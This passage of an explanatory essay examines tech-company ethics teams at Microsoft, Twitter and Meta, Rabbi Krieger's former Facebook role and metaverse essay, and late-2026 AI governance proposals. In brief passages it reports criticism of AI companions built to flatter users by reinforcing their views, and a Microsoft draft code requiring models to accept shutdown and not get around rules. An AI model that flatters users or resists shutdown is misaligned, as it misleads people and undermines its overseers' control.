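Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which wrote company-wide rules and helped to review sensitive uses. The company said that it had also put more people in product teams to apply those rules. One former member of the closed team told Platformer that colleagues hadn't known how to apply the office's principles, and that the team's job was to show them. Joanna Bryson, professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, believed that Microsoft had embedded its principles across the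 organisation. But she told Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, that the effort was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra central team.

Even when Microsoft had a central team, however, it didn't always take the team's advice. The team warned that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written prompts, could imitate living artists so well that its images were almost impossible to tell from their work. It suggested blocking artists' names in prompts, or setting up a marketplace that would sell an artist's work when someone searched for their name. Employees said Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a few test countries, but Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns.

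Where ethics staff sit therefore probably matters less than what they can require. A specialist inside a product team who can send a disputed feature to an independent committee has more power than a central team that can only give advice. A few of Ali's interviewees worked under a system like this, in which product teams had to complete an impact assessment at the start and a committee had to approve any sensitive use. Such a committee needs some central staff, so Bryson's doubt about doing without them seems right.

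Ali favours formal reviews, but she warned in Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023) that a product team might complete only the parts it liked. Some interviewees suggested paying bonuses to teams that make a product less biased or cancel one with a serious problem. That would give product teams a reason to ask, as Krieger wanted, whether their product should exist.

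Twitter is a poor test of either arrangement because its new owner, Elon Musk, doesn't seem to have wanted one. Soon after he took over in late 2022, the company dismissed its entire ethical AI team, led by Rumman Chowdhury. The team had worked to make Twitter's algorithms more transparent and fair, VentureBeat explained. The layoffs covered almost half the workforce, including the human rights team. Musk said there was no choice when the company was losing more than $4 million a day, The Quint reported. This appears to fit Krieger's point about belt-tightening, but the Berkman Klein Center (2023) quoted Chowdhury as saying that people mistook such work for part of a "woke liberal agenda" when it was scientific. Her team had expected the cut and hurried to publish months of research before Musk arrived, according to Bove.

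### Safety work at Meta since the closure

Meta continued some work of this kind without Krieger's team. By March 2023, more than 50,000 full-time employees had taken a civil rights course launched the previous July, according to Meta (2023). That is far more people than Krieger's team could have met in workshops, but the figure does not show whether anyone designed a product differently afterwards.

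Later evidence from former employees is less flattering. Cayce Savage, who had researched young people's use of Meta's virtual reality products, said in written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that required legal reviews made research with anyone under 18 much slower, while product teams and leaders wanted results as fast as possible. Meta has replied that it never had a blanket ban on research about children under 13 and that it has studied youth safety in virtual reality. Savage's complaint, however, was that the company made the work difficult, not that it banned it. In August 2026 Arturo Béjar, a former safety engineer at Meta, testified that his concerns about child safety had been ignored, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Whistleblower Says Mark Zuckerberg Is Only Pretending to Care About Child Safety*.

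Savage and Béjar are both critics of the company, and neither was describing a team like Krieger's. But by Krieger's reasoning, child safety is the kind of work that should do well, because parents notice the harm and hate it. Meta paid people to work on it, but according to both critics, the company slowed their research or didn't act on their warnings. A budget for safety staff is therefore weak evidence that anyone listens to them.

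Meta has also kept reorganising. In October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs from its AI unit, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). Bloomberg didn't describe them as ethics jobs. Alexandr Wang, who announced the cuts, wrote that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". Product managers in a hurry may object to ethics advisers for the same reason, because consulting them adds another conversation.

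Zuckerberg has since given a commercial reason for caution that doesn't depend on what users like. According to Kanchwala in *'Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities'*, he said that companies face major liability if their AI systems cause harm, and that Meta had delayed the release of its AI product Muse for additional checks. The threat of a lawsuit lets safety staff show managers a measurable cost of doing nothing, which Ali's intern spent three months looking for.

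## Krieger's writing after Meta, and who should govern AI

Krieger now leads Chochmat HaLev, a progressive Jewish community in Berkeley, California. His fullest public argument about technology since leaving Meta is *Jews and the Metaverse*, an essay published in autumn 2023 in Sapir, a journal of Jewish ideas. He writes that he spent his final weeks at the company briefing its leaders on the harms the metaverse might cause, just after Facebook had renamed itself Meta and made the metaverse its top priority. He dates those weeks to the end of 2021, though Engadget reported that he left slightly later, in 2022.

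### The case for a better metaverse

Krieger uses "metaverse" to mean a version of the internet in which people move through a network of virtual worlds as avatars, digital figures that represent them, instead of scrolling through pages. Anyone can build a world in this network, which has no single owner. People used early versions on ordinary screens, mostly to play games. Krieger saw the real promise in headsets and glasses, and later perhaps in contact lenses or brain implants. He expected people to use the metaverse for shopping, exercise and education too.

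Krieger argues that Meta couldn't keep people safe in the metaverse by copying what it did on Facebook. His evidence is a test by Emily Baker-White, a BuzzFeed reporter, who used Meta's Horizon tool to build a world called "The Qniverse". She covered its skies with slogans that Meta had promised to remove from its platforms, such as "vaccines cause autism". Meta's filters missed them. She had to report the world three times before Meta reviewed it, and the company then decided that it broke no rules, which suggests the problem wasn't only technical.

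Krieger also gives more general reasons to expect trouble in the metaverse. People there interact live, so by the time a moderator notices abuse, it has already happened. They mostly talk, and speech is harder for software to check than text. Harmful images are harder to detect in three dimensions. Harassment is more traumatic for someone who feels physically present, and devices that simulate touch could make it worse. Headsets also record eye movements, heart rate and many other kinds of data, which could help companies predict and influence what people buy. Automatic transcription has improved a lot since 2023, which weakens his point about speech, but it still can't flag an insult until after it has been spoken.

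Colleagues working on these products kept telling him they wanted the metaverse to be as much like real life as possible. Krieger replied that they should make it better than real life, which is full of "toxicity, polarization, and exclusion". He believed virtual worlds could offer people better ways to meet and form communities, partly because the users who build a world also set its rules of behaviour. A synagogue, for example, could create a space known for its warmth and not tolerate bullying there.

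He says less about what designers should do differently, but Meta's Horizon Worlds provides an example that he doesn't mention. In February 2022, after women had reported that other users groped their avatars, Meta put an invisible boundary around each avatar that kept others almost four feet away by default, a protection nobody has in real life. Meta added it two months after opening the service to adults in the United States and Canada, whereas Krieger wanted safeguards to come before launch.

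Krieger's warning about the "lowest common denominator" is about what a system rewards. Social media companies decided early on to put freedom of expression first, and described their products as open forums or town squares. Krieger says some of them later used those phrases as "fig leaves" for not moderating firmly, because toxic content attracts attention, which helps sell advertising. He expects the same result if designers carry those incentives into the metaverse.

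This is hard to reconcile with his remark to Fortune a year earlier that nobody wants to be on a platform with toxic speech. People can dislike a quarrel and still read it to the end, so both claims may be true. If they are, users' dislike of toxic speech gives a company much less reason to remove it than he implied.

Krieger uses games as evidence that civility can be good for business. A year after launch, Horizon Worlds had fewer than 200,000 users, less than half of Meta's target, while Roblox reported 250 million a month and Fortnite more than 70 million. He suggests that Roblox and Fortnite did better partly because makers of children's games had to build places parents would accept, and that many adults also preferred those places.

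The comparison is weak. Roblox and Fortnite were established games that ran on devices people already owned, whereas Horizon Worlds required a headset. Roblox and Fortnite also have a worse safety record than he implies. In December 2022 Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, agreed to pay $520 million to settle two US Federal Trade Commission cases. One alleged that Fortnite exposed children to harassment by switching on voice and text chat by default. Epic had good reason to reassure parents, but according to the commission it resisted when employees urged it, as early as 2017, to make voice chat optional.

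### How far this goes beyond his case at Facebook

Krieger argued in 2021 that harms are easier to prevent while a design can still change. In Sapir he applies the same argument to a whole medium whose basic rules were still undecided. A Facebook product team could add a reporting button to a feature in a few weeks, but it couldn't easily undo the company's decision to earn money from attention.

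In the essay, he also wants everyone to assume that metaverse products are unsafe until the companies show otherwise, which they would have to do before giving the public open access. Governments treat new medicines in roughly this way. At Facebook, his team had to persuade colleagues that a product might hurt someone. Under the essay's rule, a product team with no answer to a warning would have had to wait.

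However, a drug company knows what evidence it must produce and which regulator will judge it, and Krieger specifies neither for the metaverse. Many of the harms he lists also come from how large numbers of people treat each other, which is difficult to test in advance. His demand concerns "open access", which seems to allow trials with a limited group. These trials would help with the groping problem, which testers could notice quickly, but probably much less with slow effects on a society.

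Krieger also calls for pressure from outside companies. He asks Jewish organisations to demand safeguards, to join only the virtual worlds whose owners protect users, and to teach parents about the risks. "We can't rely on technology companies or wait for policymakers," he writes. He wants communities to press their demands while regulators work on rules. He clearly doesn't think that companies' own efforts are enough, even though he had led one of them, but he doesn't say that his team failed.

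It's unclear how much pressure such communities can apply. The owner of a popular virtual world loses almost nothing if a synagogue stays out, and the synagogue's teenagers may go there anyway because their friends do. Krieger's example of parents pledging together to keep children off phones until a certain age is more promising. A child can accept having no phone much more easily if nobody else in the class has one, as David Zvi Kalman, a scholar of Judaism and technology, explains in another essay in the same issue of Sapir (*Technology*, 2023).

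On the 2021 panel, Krieger wanted to ask whether a product should exist at all, but in the essay he more or less takes the metaverse's arrival for granted. He predicted that having an outpost there would soon be as common as having a website, which hadn't happened by late 2026. In arguing for early work, he leaves out the risk of spending effort on a technology that few people end up using.

### What he has said about the Facebook job since

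Krieger has described his work at Facebook in several interviews. In *What does it feel like to believe in God?* (2024), a June episode of the podcast Search Engine that is mainly about religion, he said he had laughed when a recruiter called the job "chief ethics officer at Facebook" because it sounded like a headline from the satirical newspaper The Onion. He came to love the job. He admitted that he hadn't transformed the company's business model or removed every harm, but said he had built a team of about 40 that reviewed hundreds of products before release, mostly early in their development.

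Press reports put the team at about two dozen people when it closed. It may have shrunk after Krieger left, or he may have counted people whom the reporters didn't. "Hundreds" of products is also vague. If it means 300 over two years, the team handled about three a week, and could have discussed some seriously but only looked quickly at others. He named no product that Facebook changed or dropped as a result.

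Krieger said that the teams he advised rarely faced a choice between right and wrong. He gave the example of end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone except the sender and recipient from reading a message. It protects privacy, but it also stops the company from finding messages about human trafficking or child abuse. Krieger's job was to explain that conflict and help the team make a deliberate choice. Engineers often wanted a yes or no, and he told Search Engine that he never gave them one.

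He gave the same account elsewhere. In *Not Your Bubbe's Rabbi*, an undated interview apparently from 2023, he told Kustanowitz that his job was to "bring complexity into the conversation". He had begun rabbinical training while at Meta, and he said it had taught him not to tell people what to do. On a December 2024 episode of Kalman's podcast *Belief in the Future* (2024), he said he "wasn't there to give a kosher stamp", according to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Does Religion Have Wisdom for Tech?* (2025). He also repeated his hope that virtual worlds could improve on real life.

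This method suits encryption, where reasonable people disagree and both options protect someone. Meta made encryption the default in Messenger in December 2023, and Krieger hasn't said what his team advised. The method works less well when users' safety conflicts with the company's revenue, because a manager with a bonus at stake can deliberately decide to accept the harm. Krieger told Search Engine that his cases generally didn't involve that conflict, but the intern whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had faced it.

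It also differs from Krieger's work on the metaverse, where he told colleagues what to aim for and told the company's leaders that their existing approach to safety wouldn't be nearly enough. He was apparently willing to give an answer when he thought the stakes were high enough, or perhaps when he was about to leave.

### His remarks on AI

The 2023 essay doesn't mention AI, although it appeared almost a year after ChatGPT. Krieger's most direct public remarks on AI come from a sermon for the Jewish new year on 22 September 2025, *Turning Toward Erev Rosh Hashanah Drash (Teaching) 2025/5786* (Krieger, 2025). He told his congregation that he spends half his time advising companies such as TikTok, Google and Pixar on "how to responsibly deploy AI", but he didn't say what he advises them to do.

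He went on to criticise AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. He said that more than 100 million people, including 72% of American teenagers, were turning to them instead of human relationships because a bot won't judge or reject them. In his view, the bots "are designed to reinforce our preconceived notions", while people grow through relationships that challenge them and require compromise.

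The 72% figure matches a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of media. The 72% were teenagers who had used an AI companion at least once, and only about a third of those surveyed had used one for social interaction or relationships. Krieger therefore overstated how many had replaced people with bots. His complaint about design doesn't depend on the number, though. A companion that always agrees is pleasant to use, and a company that earns more when people use it longer has little reason to make it argue with them. Krieger criticized social media in a similar way in Sapir, but in the sermon he urged worshippers to seek out real relationships and didn't propose changing the products.

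There is little else. An older biography from Chochmat HaLev describes him as fostering "authentic connection amidst digital distraction", but he doesn't seem to have developed that phrase into an argument.

Krieger appears not to have commented publicly on whether AI companies should govern themselves. His closest remark is a general one to Kustanowitz, that government, business and civil society can't solve today's problems separately. That fits his years at the World Economic Forum, but he was talking about his career, so the remark shouldn't be taken as a position on AI policy.

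### Company rules and proposed laws in late 2026

AI companies still write many of their own rules. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft puts human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and completing its task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft in training, but planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

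A company that writes its rules before training a model is following Krieger's advice at Facebook to start early. But Microsoft's code covers how a model should behave, not whether the company should release one that doesn't comply. Microsoft can also rewrite the code or overrule the staff who apply it, as employees said it did with Bing Image Creator.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a law that would require the leading AI developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their offices. The law would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

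These proposals would add some of what Krieger's demand for proof lacked, including outside testers and an authority able to say no. They would also apply earlier, since a government could step in during training, while Krieger's demand in Sapir concerned public release. Krieger's and Amodei's proposals are about different technologies, and Krieger hasn't endorsed Amodei's.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term describes regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. The worry is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford lawyers and safety testers that a new competitor can't, and a mandatory wait could protect whoever is ahead. But Amodei aimed the rules at the leading developers, so they would restrict Anthropic and might not apply to a small company until it caught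 up. Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a reason to look closely at who would design the tests and who could overrule the results, but it doesn't show that voluntary rules would protect the public better.
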